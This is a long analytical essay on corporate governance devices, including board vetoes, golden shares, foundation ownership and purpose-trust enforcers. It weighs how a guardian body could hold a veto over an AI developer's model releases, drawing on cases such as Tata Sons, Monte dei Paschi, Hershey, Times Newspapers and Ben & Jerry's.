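The Supreme Court said that a charity's nominee owes duties to both the company and the charity, including the charity's "nameless, faceless beneficiaries". Directors must already by law consider employees, the community and the environment as well as shareholders, and a charity's nominee must serve "pure, unadulterated public interest". The judges saw little reason for the two duties to conflict. They reasoned that businesses exist to succeed and make profits, so what suited majority shareholders that were charities need not harm anyone else, unless somebody was siphoning off money.

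In *Supreme Court on Directors' Duties in the Tata/Mistry Case*, the legal scholar Umakanth Varottil finds much of this reasoning unsound. He argues that company law usually permits a veto to exist, and that courts should ask whether directors breached their duties when they used it. The court relied on Tata Sons being a private holding company, but directors of every kind of company have a duty of independent judgment. If a nominee's duties conflict, the duty to the company normally comes first.

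Varottil objects most to the weight the court gave to the trusts' charitable character. By that logic, government nominees at a state-owned company could ignore its other shareholders in the name of the public interest, while a private investor's nominees would have different duties. A nominee who put the company first might even face a claim from the body that nominated her. Varottil adds that later courts may not have to follow these passages, because the judges were deciding only whether the veto oppressed the minority.

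He seems right about the duties, and the judgment would give a safety veto even less support than it gives the Tata trusts. The trusts depend on dividends, so they usually want Tata Sons to make money. A guardian that wanted to pause a profitable model would be asking its nominees to accept a loss for the company to protect outsiders. The court could treat the two duties as compatible partly because it did not have to consider such a case.

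A later legal opinion limited how far the trusts could rely on the judgment. In October 2024, soon after Ratan Tata died and his half-brother Noel succeeded him as the trusts' chair, the two main trusts resolved to control their nominees more tightly. Under the proposed protocol, nominees would ask the trustees how to vote on certain matters and follow their guidance. If a nominee disobeyed, the trustees would immediately consider withdrawing the nomination. Milwaukee Sun's *Tata Sons-Trusts row* reports that Rohinton Nariman, a former Supreme Court judge, examined the protocol in April 2025 and concluded that the trustees could share their views with nominees, but that nominees had to decide for themselves how to vote.

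### The trustees fall out

The trustees soon disagreed among themselves. In September 2025 a majority of them refused to renominate Vijay Singh, one of their nominees on the Tata Sons board, although Noel Tata and another nominee, Venu Srinivasan, supported him. Singh left the board, so the trusts had only two nominees left, Noel Tata and Srinivasan, and both had to agree to form a majority. In October senior government ministers met representatives of both camps in Delhi. Later that month, Noel Tata's side declined to renew the term of Mehli Mistry, a trustee from the opposing camp.

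The dispute spread to the company in 2026. On 12 August Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the executive chairman, told the board that he would leave when his term ended in February 2027. The next day the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and five other trusts passed resolutions accepting his decision, and asked the company to help form a committee to choose a successor. Darius Khambata, a former trustee, says all the trustees agreed to start that process, but EconoTimes' *Khambata Says Tata Trustees Agreed to Start Successor Committee Process* (2026) points out that the trusts' announcement does not establish that they all agreed.

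On 17 September Chandrasekaran told the board that he had reconsidered and would serve another five years. According to Joshi (2026), *What Tata Trusts' suits in Bombay High Court say*, four directors, including Srinivasan, supported him, Noel Tata opposed him, and Chandrasekaran abstained. The nominees had therefore split one to one. Harish Manwani, who was chairing that item, used a casting vote and treated the resolution as passed.

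The trusts argue that a casting vote can only break a tie in the whole board, and that a vote of four to one is not a tie. Singhvi called the nominees' approval an "entry gate" that the resolution had never passed through. Tata Sons says the reappointment is valid. The trusts rely on an opinion from the former chief justice D. Y. Chandrachud. Moneycontrol's *Tata Sons ने नोएल टाटा की आपत्ति खारिज की* (2026) reports that the company has opinions from U. U. Lalit, another former chief justice, and the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna.

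The trusts' reading appears to fit the wording better. If the chairman could break a tie between the nominees, the veto would disappear whenever they disagreed, and the decision would pass to a member of the board that the veto is supposed to restrain. The company's best reply may be that shareholders replaced a unanimity requirement with a majority vote so that a single nominee could no longer block a decision. With only two nominees, the trusts' reading lets either of them do so again.

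The board used the same method on a decision that may matter more. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wants Tata Sons to list its shares under the bank's rules for large finance companies. Noel Tata proposed a reorganisation that would keep the company private. On 30 November the board rejected his plan because it would make it harder for the company to finance its businesses, and approved a listing plan to send to the central bank. The New Indian Express's *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026) cites sources who said Chandrasekaran used his casting vote for the listing over Noel Tata's dissent. The directors agreed unanimously to help the Shapoorji Pallonji Group turn some of its stake into cash.

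A listing could also weaken the veto legally. The Supreme Court stressed in 2021 that many of the stricter governance rules did not apply to Tata Sons because it was a private company. At least a third of a listed Indian company's directors must be independent. New investors might also challenge the nominees' rights again.

The trusts hold 66 percent of the shares but may be unable to settle the dispute at a shareholder meeting. Article 86 makes a meeting valid only if a representative jointly nominated by the two main trusts attends, and Joshi reports that an order from the Charity Commissioner, the official who supervises charities, has stalled the trusts' joint representation. Srinivasan has separately asked the commissioner for an inquiry. He says the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust issued a resolution on the eve of the September vote to stop him from taking part, according to The New Indian Express'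 *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026). Without Srinivasan, Noel Tata would have been the only nominee present, and Manwani would have had no tie to break.

The family is also divided. Outlook India's *Jimmy Tata Backs N Chandrasekaran’s Third Term* (2026) reported that in November Jimmy Tata, Ratan's younger brother, backed Chandrasekaran's third term and the central bank's position on listing.

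### What a boardroom veto offers an AI developer's guardian

Directors see board papers, question managers and hear about plans before the company carries them out. If a guardian had directors on an AI developer's board, it could learn of a worrying test result before the developer decided whether to release the model. The charter should explicitly allow those directors to show board papers to the guardian and its technical advisers, to prevent disputes over consultation like the one between Mistry and Ratan Tata.

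Article 121A has two features worth copying. It requires managers to bring named decisions to the board, and it covers how the parent company votes in its subsidiaries. An AI developer might train its models in one subsidiary and sell access through another, and a veto over only the parent's own decisions could fail to cover either activity. Tata Power's deal shows that the clause also needs a penalty for managers who sign a deal before seeking the board's approval.

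It is encouraging that India's Supreme Court examined a veto as broad as Tata's and let it stand, although the ruling would not bind a Delaware judge. It helped that the trusts owned most of the shares, because they could argue that they were accepting less control than they were entitled to. A guardian with a single share could not make that argument.

Divided loyalty is harder to fix through careful drafting. A director who blocks a model has to justify the decision as good for the company, or at least as a fair balance of interests if the developer is a public benefit corporation. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust have the same difficulty. A guardian with a golden share mostly avoids it, because it vetoes decisions as a shareholder, and shareholders are generally freer than directors to vote as they please. The guardian would learn less about the company than a director would,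 but an observer's seat like the one Novo Nordisk gave Lars Rebien Sørensen could make up for much of that.

Ties are easier to prevent. The charter could require an odd number of guardian directors, set a short deadline for filling vacancies, and bar the chairman from using a casting vote when the guardian directors' votes are counted separately. If they still split because one is ill or abstains, the company could hold the model back for a few days while the full guardian body votes. A vote of the full body would not have settled the dispute at the Tata trusts, because the trustees were divided too, so the charter should also name an outsider to decide if the guardian cannot.

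The drafter should also settle what happens while a dispute is in court. On 27 November the Bombay High Court refused to stop the board meeting planned for the 30th, but made any decisions taken there subject to the outcome of the case. The next hearing is on 21 January 2027, 126 days after the disputed vote. At Tarn, the imaginary AI developer, a ninety-day training run started on the day of such a vote would have finished five weeks before the hearing. The charter could instead provide that a disputed decision has no effect until a court or arbitrator rules on it, and set a fast procedure so that one stubborn director cannot hold up the company for months.

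## How foundation-owned and steward-owned companies fare over time

The overhaul at Novo Nordisk and the dispute at Tata Sons are unusually dramatic single cases, but Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to look for patterns. On average, these companies earn about as much as others, borrow less and last longer. It is much less clear whether the purposes behind them also last.

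### Profits, debt and managers in Denmark

Theory gives good reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Slides from Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance list several: nobody in charge gains personally from the profits, the foundation's wealth depends on one business, no bidder can take over a badly run company, and managers may gain influence over the people meant to supervise them.

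Foundation-owned companies have performed roughly as well as other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. Slides summarising that study also cite later work that found good performance in Germany and no difference in risk-adjusted stock returns. A more recent summary, *Steward Ownership Lessons from Enterprise Foundations* (2025), describes profitability as similar and growth as "perhaps slower".

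The most detailed evidence on how these companies behave comes from *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018). The researchers followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others, excluding financial firms. Foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, compared with 38 for companies in general, so the researchers also compared them separately with larger firms and with family firms.

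Foundation-owned companies relied less on debt than other companies did. Equity financed 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, the gap was 11 percentage points compared with all other firms and 6 points compared with family firms. Low debt would help an AI developer get through a pause because it would owe less interest while its income fell.

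Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers at each company. A loss-making year eliminated that difference in the full sample, though not clearly among larger firms. Thomsen and colleagues read this as a sign that foundations react quickly to bad results, which fits what happened at Novo Nordisk. A manager who agrees to a costly pause might therefore lose their job, unless the foundation's charter treats the resulting loss differently from any other.

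Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on a broader index of long-term behaviour (from zero to one), and the rest scored 0.46. The gap is statistically significant but small. Among larger firms, foundation-owned ones scored lower on the part of the index that covers investment.

### Where the forty-year figure comes from

Advocates of steward-ownership often quote a much more striking figure, that steward-owned companies are around six times more likely to exist after 40 years. Corporate Rebels, a website about new ways of running companies, credits this finding to Copenhagen Business School. The published article gives foundation-owned companies a 30 percent chance of surviving beyond 40 years and other companies 10 percent, a ratio of three.

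The "six times" figure probably comes from an unfinished draft of the same study. That draft, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), puts the chances at 60 percent and 10 percent, and still has "XX" and "YY" in place of some sample sizes. Its cover date is later than the journal's acceptance of the final article, but its references stop around 2014, so it is almost certainly the older version. The published figures are therefore the better ones to quote.

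Even the survival rates need careful reading. The researchers recorded which companies disappeared over about a decade and used their ages to estimate how likely a company was to reach a given age; they did not follow any company for forty years. They counted mergers and takeovers as disappearances, along with bankruptcies. A charter that forbids the foundation to sell therefore improves the survival rate almost by definition, whether or not the company is any healthier.

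A bigger problem is that most of these companies became foundation-owned long after they were started. Typically a founder builds a business for about thirty years and then donates it to a foundation, perhaps because no heir wants to run it. Companies that failed earlier could not become foundation-owned, so their failures are all counted in the other group.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 companies start in the same year, and that 200 are alive after 30 years and 150 after 40. In year 30, the founders of 20 surviving companies give them to foundations. Suppose this has no effect on survival, so 75 percent of both groups reach year 40 (15 of the 20 foundation-owned companies and 135 of the other 180). A researcher who counts from the founding date will still find that 75 percent of foundation-owned companies reached year 40, compared with 14 percent of the others (135 of 980), and foundation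 ownership will seem to make survival five times as likely.

Starting the count at year 30 removes this error, because both groups then have a survival rate of 75 percent. Thomsen and colleagues did something similar with real data and found that, among companies that reached year 30, about 80 percent of the ordinary ones were gone by year 60, compared with only 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. Survivorship therefore does not seem to explain the whole gap, although some of the foundations will have taken over after year 30.

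Founders also choose which companies to donate. Suppose that of the 200 companies alive in year 30, half are solid businesses with a 90 percent chance of lasting another decade, and half are weak ones with a 60 percent chance. If all twenty donated companies are solid, 18 of them survive, or 90 percent. Of the remaining 180, 132 survive, or 73 percent. The foundations again appear to improve survival when they have had no effect, and this time measuring survival from a later date does not correct the comparison. The published article acknowledges that such selection is very likely.

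Comparing foundation-owned companies with family firms partly addresses this problem, since families also tend to hold on to their companies. After the usual controls, Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference in closures between the two groups. Companies may last because they have a committed owner of any kind, in which case a legal lock adds little to a company's own chances of survival.

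### Distance, and the foundation that lost its bank

Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Steen Thomsen avoided some of these problems by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other to see why some do better than others. Their paper *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) covers 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. "Managerial distance" means, roughly, how far a foundation's structure puts its board in the position of an outside owner who judges the company by its results, instead of making it a second management team. Companies with more distance performed better. The two returned to the subject in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), and research on 110 companies again found a strong positive relationship between distance and performance.

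Well-run companies may be more likely to set up separate boards, so the distance between foundation and company might not cause the better performance. The finding still supports the critics who objected to Lars Rebien Sørensen chairing both Novo Nordisk and its foundation. The members of an AI developer's guardian should hold no jobs at the company and receive no bonuses from it, but they would need to see safety tests within days rather than wait for annual results like an ordinary outside owner.

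Foundations can themselves be badly governed. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, is favourable to foundation ownership but concludes that it needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". The best-known governance failure occurred in Italy.

Monte dei Paschi di Siena, a bank that dates from 1472, became a joint-stock company owned by a foundation in 1995. Siena's city and provincial governments appointed most of the foundation's governing council, and the bank's dividends funded many local activities. Many other Italian banking foundations reduced their stakes in their banks and diversified, but Siena's kept control. In 2006 the foundation's president, Giuseppe Mussari, became chairman of the bank, so the two had very little independence from each other.

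In late 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis, the bank agreed to pay about €9 billion for Antonveneta, a smaller Italian bank. It had to issue new shares to help pay for the purchase, and the foundation bought many of them to keep its majority. When the bank needed more capital in 2011, the foundation borrowed heavily to buy more shares. The bank's shares then collapsed, and the foundation had to sell most of its holding to repay its lenders. By 2014 it owned about 2.5 percent of the bank and had lost most of its wealth. The Italian state rescued the bank in 2017 and became its majority owner.

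The foundation did use its blocking power once during the decline. In December 2013 the bank's managers wanted to raise €3 billion quickly by issuing shares. The foundation, which still had about a third of the existing shares, used its votes to delay the issue until the following spring so that it could sell shares to pay its own debts before the new ones diluted its stake. The delay left the bank waiting for capital it badly needed.

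A guardian should never have to buy shares to keep its power. Leading AI developers raise new money so often that a guardian with an ordinary 51 percent stake would have to choose, probably within a year or two, between losing its majority and bankrupting itself to buy more shares. Shares with ten votes each, like Novo Nordisk's, postpone that choice for a long time, and a golden share avoids it altogether.

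### The company, the structure and the purpose

The forty-year Danish survival curves measure whether companies stay in business, not whether their ownership structure and purpose last. A safety veto is worth having only if both do. Monte dei Paschi would count as a great success on the Danish measure, because the bank is still in business after more than 550 years. But its foundation lost control of the bank, so the structure failed, and much of the purpose was lost too because the foundation had far less money to spend on Siena.

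There is some evidence that foundation ownership lasts. In the published Danish study, foundations' stakes varied less over time than those of other large owners, including families. Purpose Economy says ownership is four times as stable as at other companies. That figure may come from the unfinished draft, which divided the average size of the largest stake by how much it varied. The result was about twice as high for foundation-owned companies in the full sample, and more than four times as high in a matched sample whose relevance the researchers doubted. Some of this stability also comes simply from charters that forbid a sale.

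Whether a company keeps its purpose is harder to measure than whether it survives. In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a researcher on a study of companies in 28 countries reports that foundation-owned firms scored roughly 8 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings are more relevant to purpose than survival is, but they give credit for policies and published reports as well as for conduct. They would not show whether an owner had ever turned down a profitable product because it was dangerous.

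A purpose can also fade while the legal arrangements stay in place. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker kept an independent board with legal authority over its social mission. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Purpose Economy that this worked well for about 20 years, until the Unilever managers who had made the agreement left. He said their successors thought it foolish and overruled the board, which sued. An AI developer's leaders could change much faster, and the new ones might not feel bound by a veto their predecessors had welcomed.

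### Who votes at Bosch, Zeiss and Patagonia

Founders have tried several ways of making the structure last. They differ mainly in whether the people with the votes also receive the profits:

| Company | Votes | Shares with a claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | An industrial trust has about 93%, the Bosch family about 7% | A charitable foundation has about 94% |
| Carl Zeiss | The Carl Zeiss Foundation has 100% | The same foundation has 100% |
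| Patagonia | The Patagonia Purpose Trust has 100% | A nonprofit group, the Holdfast Collective, has 98% |
| A company with a Purpose veto share | Its stewards have 99%, a nonprofit has 1% and a veto | Depends on the company |

Bosch, the German engineering company, gives nearly all its votes to a trust with almost no financial stake, while the charitable foundation that owns most of the shares has no votes. The trust could therefore order a halt at Bosch without cutting its own budget. However, its members include current and former Bosch executives, so the arrangement is much better at shielding the company from outside pressure than at stopping it from harming others.

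The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It is the sole owner of the optics company Carl Zeiss and the specialist glassmaker Schott, and its charter prevents it from selling them. Until a reform in 2004, the foundation ran both businesses itself rather than through separate companies. Both groups now have subsidiaries on the stock market, so they can raise money from outsiders without giving up any votes in the parent. An AI developer could do the same with a subsidiary that sells access to its models, although the subsidiary's outside shareholders would press for new releases.

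The family behind the clothing company Patagonia gave it away in 2022. A trust that the family still guides holds voting shares amounting to only 2 percent of the total, and profits that the company does not reinvest go to the Holdfast Collective for environmental work. Triodos notes that critics have since attacked Patagonia for using the same factories as fast-fashion brands. The company set improvement targets but said it could not fix the industry's problems alone. An AI developer under pressure to pause could similarly argue that pausing alone would not solve the problem if its rivals continued.

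### The veto share, used or unused

The Purpose Foundation's veto share is a kind of golden share, so it is the closest of these models to a safety veto. The foundation helped Ecosia, a search engine that spends its profits on fighting deforestation, adopt one in 2018. According to Triodos, the foundation can stop Ecosia from spending its profits on anything else and can block a sale of control to people who do not work on the business.

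One foundation holds golden shares in many companies, which saves small firms the cost of creating their own guardians. According to Purpose Economy, the companies in turn elect an Entrepreneurs' Council, which must approve appointments to the foundation's three-person board and any change to its articles. This keeps the foundation from imposing new principles on companies that never agreed to them. The same arrangement would be dangerous in AI, because developers could refuse to reappoint anyone who had paused their models. A safer version would let the companies comment on candidates but not approve them.

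The same account mentions no case in which the foundation refused its consent. That is weak evidence of how it would use its veto, because founders who choose this model rarely want to sell. Outsiders cannot know what the foundation would do if a determined majority of stewards wanted to sell for their own profit. It could turn out never to use the veto, and a drafter who cites the veto's wording as a precedent has no known dispute to show that it works.

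### Germany's planned company with locked assets

German campaigners want a legal form that would make the veto share unnecessary. According to Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market foundation that opposes the idea, the previous government listed it as item 37 of 41 in a growth plan in the summer of 2024, shortly before collapsing. The next coalition put it in its programme in spring 2025, and in February 2026 the justice and finance ministries outlined a design in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

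The new company would have to keep all its profits, and nobody could ever lift that rule, even by amending the articles or converting the company to another legal form. To close loopholes, the ministries would also ban bonuses and loans whose returns depend on profit. Members could not sell or bequeath their membership, and would normally have one vote each. An outside auditing association would check every year or two that the company was following the profit rule. If the company closed, any money left after it had paid its creditors and departing members would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

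Critics object mainly to the permanence. The Deutscher Anwaltverein (2026), the German bar association, warned in August that the lock would make financing harder, direct capital to less useful places and stop companies from passing to better owners. Meanwhile, a motion in the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, urged the government to present a bill as soon as possible. In November, an opponent's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the form as a government plan.

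The ban on profit-related pay would be useful in an AI developer because it would give managers one less reason to resist a pause. But the lock protects money, not safety. Two smaller ideas in the ministries' outline come closer to a safety veto. A founder who brings in a business could have veto rights, and founders might be able to write other permanent rules, such as one on the company's line of business. But the veto as described would belong to the founder, who may be the person who most needs oversight.

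### Slow money in a fast race

Such a company would also struggle to pay for frontier AI. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every business, because a foundation-owned company needs solid equity and enough cash flow to finance much of its own growth. A developer that earned 12 percent a year on its capital and reinvested everything would double in size in about six years, while a rival that raised outside money and doubled every year would grow to 64 times its original size.

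Some of the Danish companies are dynamic businesses, including shipping and engineering firms, and Purpose Economy credits foundation-owned companies with more than half of Denmark's private spending on research and development. Drug companies, however, can work patiently because a patent protects a successful medicine from copies for years. An AI developer's lead over its rivals may last only months, so it loses far more by waiting.

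Slower growth could be an advantage if the aim is caution. A foundation that accepted it might let a developer test each model for longer and skip some releases. That would make the developer safer, but if it fell far behind, the most dangerous models would come from competitors in which the foundation had no vote.

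## Who can enforce a guardian's rights

A foundation or trust can keep its shares and still lose its influence if the company ignores it and nobody can take the matter to court. Even if the company respects its rights, the foundation or trust may neglect its own purpose. The people who can sue when the company ignores those rights often cannot sue over this neglect.

Courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. At Skerry Ferries, the imaginary company that needs the island council's consent to close a route, the council could sue if managers closed one without its consent. An islander who could no longer reach her job probably could not, because the charter gives her no rights. If the council had agreed to the closure, company law would give her no way to challenge that agreement, even if the decision was foolish.

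### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

A guardian that owns a share is well placed to defend its rights in Delaware. A company's charter works much like a contract with its shareholders, so the holder of a golden share can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to enforce the share's consent rights. Any shareholder or director can also ask the court to decide who validly sits on the board. A safety committee of the company's own directors is in a weaker position because it would be suing the company it is part of.

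Other shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, but if the company is unlisted they must own at least 2 percent of it. At an AI developer worth $500 billion, that would be $10 billion in shares. If the developer listed its shares, $2 million worth would be enough. Investors with that much at stake seem more likely to sue over a pause than over a reckless release.

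They would also probably lose. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes a July 2026 ruling as the first on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. MPower, a student lender, had run short of cash and borrowed from two investment funds on terms that let the funds raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders complained that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal. The court dismissed the case because the directors had no personal interest in the deal and the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors were uninformed.

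Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs challenged how directors handled only one of the three interests they had to balance, the shareholders' money. A plaintiff who concedes that the directors were informed and disinterested must show something close to waste, meaning that the company received essentially nothing in return. A board that read the safety tests and discussed them would almost certainly survive such a challenge, whether it then paused the model or released it.

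### Purpose trusts and their enforcers

If a guardian is a trust, somebody must also be able to sue the trustees. In an ordinary trust the beneficiaries do this, but a purpose trust may not have any. Delaware therefore allows the trust deed to name an "enforcer", a person with the right to hold the trustees to the trust's terms. According to Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), the settlor, who created the trust, can also sue, and can nominate enforcers who have not yet been born.

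Delaware revised these rules in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Laws of Delaware, Volume 85, Chapter 160*, the Court of Chancery can appoint an enforcer if the deed names none or the last one gives up the role. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but "a general public interest" is not enough. At Marl Seeds, the invented company whose trust exists to keep rare vegetables on sale, a farmer who grows those varieties for a living might qualify, but a customer who simply likes them probably would not.

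This rule is awkward for a trust to protect humanity from dangerous AI, because nearly everyone's interest in that purpose is a general public interest, so a drafter can't rely on a worried citizen to ask the court for an enforcer. The deed can give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. This prevents nuisance suits but leaves no remedy if that person is lazy or friendly with the trustees.

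Besides suing, an enforcer can often block changes to the trust. When a trust has no identifiable beneficiary, changing it by agreement normally requires every serving enforcer to consent in writing or state in writing that they do not object. An independent enforcer could therefore stop the trustees and the company from quietly weakening the trust together. Unless the deed provides otherwise, enforcers also owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally for others.

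Anthropic's trust agreement leaves enforcement to insiders. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These parties would lose money in a pause, so they have good reason to sue trustees who are too cautious and much less reason to sue trustees who do nothing.

### Attorneys general and foundation regulators

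In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue trustees who neglect a charitable purpose, without having to show any personal loss. The California attorney general's agreement with OpenAI rests on this kind of authority, which usually doesn't cover noncharitable purpose trusts.

A Danish foundation has no owners or members who could take its board to court, so a regulator, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundations that control companies. It can order an investigation, remove board members who neglect their duties and refuse changes to a foundation's charter. It checks whether the board has followed the law and the charter but leaves business judgment to the board. If a foundation controlled an AI developer and the foundation's charter required only "responsible" development, the regulator would probably have no reason to intervene over a risky release that the foundation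 had properly discussed. The regulator could, however, enforce a charter that required the foundation to object whenever a model failed a named test.

In the best-known American case of a public official overruling a company's guardian, the Hershey Trust tried to sell the chocolate maker Hershey in 2002. Milton Hershey had left control of his company to the trust, which supports a school for needy children. The trust owned a little under a third of the shares but had 77 percent of the votes, and it kept more than half of its wealth in the company. The trustees decided to sell, which would have spread the school's risk. When the plan became public in July, the share price jumped by about a quarter, and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, began protesting to save their town's main employer.

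Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a local court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale. On 4 September a judge issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the sale until a full hearing. Two weeks later the trustees rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale. The legislature then passed a law that makes it harder for a charitable trust to give up control of such a company.

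No private plaintiff could have done this so quickly. The school's alumni association later tried to challenge how the trust was run, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association lacked standing, even though its members had grown up at the school.

It is less clear that Fisher was enforcing the trust's purpose. He argued largely that the sale would harm the town, but the trust existed for the school, and his own office had reportedly encouraged the trustees to diversify earlier. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. An attorney general seeking votes in a state with many AI workers might go to court as readily to end a pause as to enforce one.

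### Times Newspapers

Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, when he already owned two other British national newspapers. The government allowed the purchase without a full competition inquiry, on conditions meant to protect the editors. Times Newspapers had to have six independent national directors, and the owner needed the approval of a majority of them to appoint or dismiss an editor. The directors also settled disputes between the editors and the publishing company, and their decision was "final and binding", according to a UK government comparison of the old and new terms. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence, so enforcement depended on the same government that had approved the sale.

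Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times for 14 years, moved to The Times after the purchase. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign. Evans refused at first, but he was quarrelling with the management and had lost the support of some senior colleagues, and he resigned after about a week. The directors' veto covered only dismissals, so they never had to vote. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times*, Evans argued that Murdoch had broken the guarantees. The directors might have backed him if he had insisted on a vote, but he would still have had to run a newspaper for an owner who wanted him gone.

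The directors did have some power over appointments. When Murdoch's company chose new editors for both papers in January 2013, the directors withheld their approval because they feared that it planned to merge the papers. The two men had to work as acting editors for most of the year.

The government replaced the conditions in 2019 with undertakings that let the papers share journalists. The culture department, DCMS (2019), found that the old arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities". According to Parallel Parliament (2019), the new terms explicitly required the minister and the competition regulator to monitor whether the undertakings were working. The directors would report to both.

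These improvements lasted less than three years. In February 2021 Murdoch's British company, News UK, asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether. The UK government's *Invitation to Comment* records that both editors and the independent directors supported the request. The UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) adds that nobody objected after the minister said she was inclined to agree. Press Gazette reported that News UK proposed replacing the directors with a committee of at least three members, which would monitor editorial independence and mediate disputes. Unlike the directors, a committee that only mediates could not impose a decision.

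The newspaper market had changed a lot in forty years, and the protections may no longer have been worth keeping. But everyone the minister might have expected to defend them worked for the company, sat on its board or had stopped paying attention. An AI developer's guardian could also agree to its own abolition after a few uneventful years, so abolishing it should require someone else's approval.

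### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever accepted far more detailed limits when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The merger agreement made a group of independent directors primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing its ingredients, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. They chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked in writing. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from the directors' side of the later lawsuit, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

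By the same account, the directors prevented the closure of a plant in Vermont and resisted cheaper ingredients. A more serious dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling its products in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's rights in Israel to its local licensee without the directors' consent. The directors sued that July. A judge refused to freeze the sale because they had not shown irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December. The sale stood, but Unilever promised to respect the directors' authority and to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

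Some Unilever shareholders also sued, because the company had not warned them about the boycott. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* reports that they lost because Unilever had kept operational control over whether the boycott took place. On that view, the independent directors could decide to leave a market but needed Unilever to carry out the decision.

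In November 2024 the directors sued again. Fortune (2024) reported their claim that Unilever had blocked four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later added that Unilever had suppressed a post about Donald Trump's inauguration and pushed out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. They cite a performance review that criticised him for giving in to the board's demands. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says Stever resigned voluntarily, so the two sides dispute the same distinction that decided Evans's case.

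Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in December 2025. Within days Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve as a Ben & Jerry's director, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. The limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). By late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever. None of these changes followed a written request from a majority of the independent directors. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) gives the defence's view that the companies had lawfully applied governance rules.

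On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, which they had done because the company was a party to the merger agreement and they were not. He reasoned that the agreement listed the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include a right to sue for the company (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He did not decide whether Unilever had broken its promises about the social mission.

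The directors had warned that this reading would make their rights "illusory", because only Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, could then sue Unilever. The judge acknowledged a tension between the authority the agreement granted and its limits on lawsuits, but he followed the wording. His reading may well be correct as contract law. If so, for 26 years the directors had almost no way to enforce in court the strong veto the agreement gave them.

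Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the old directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments under the 2022 settlement. But Magnum is moving ahead before a verdict. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation with another. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes the co-founder Ben Cohen, who considers the appointments improper, and a spokesperson who says they give the company the governance that the merger agreement requires. Even if the old directors eventually win, the company may have operated without them for a year or more by then.

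### Six ways to lose the power

A drafter can guard against most of what happened in these cases, though each protection has a cost.

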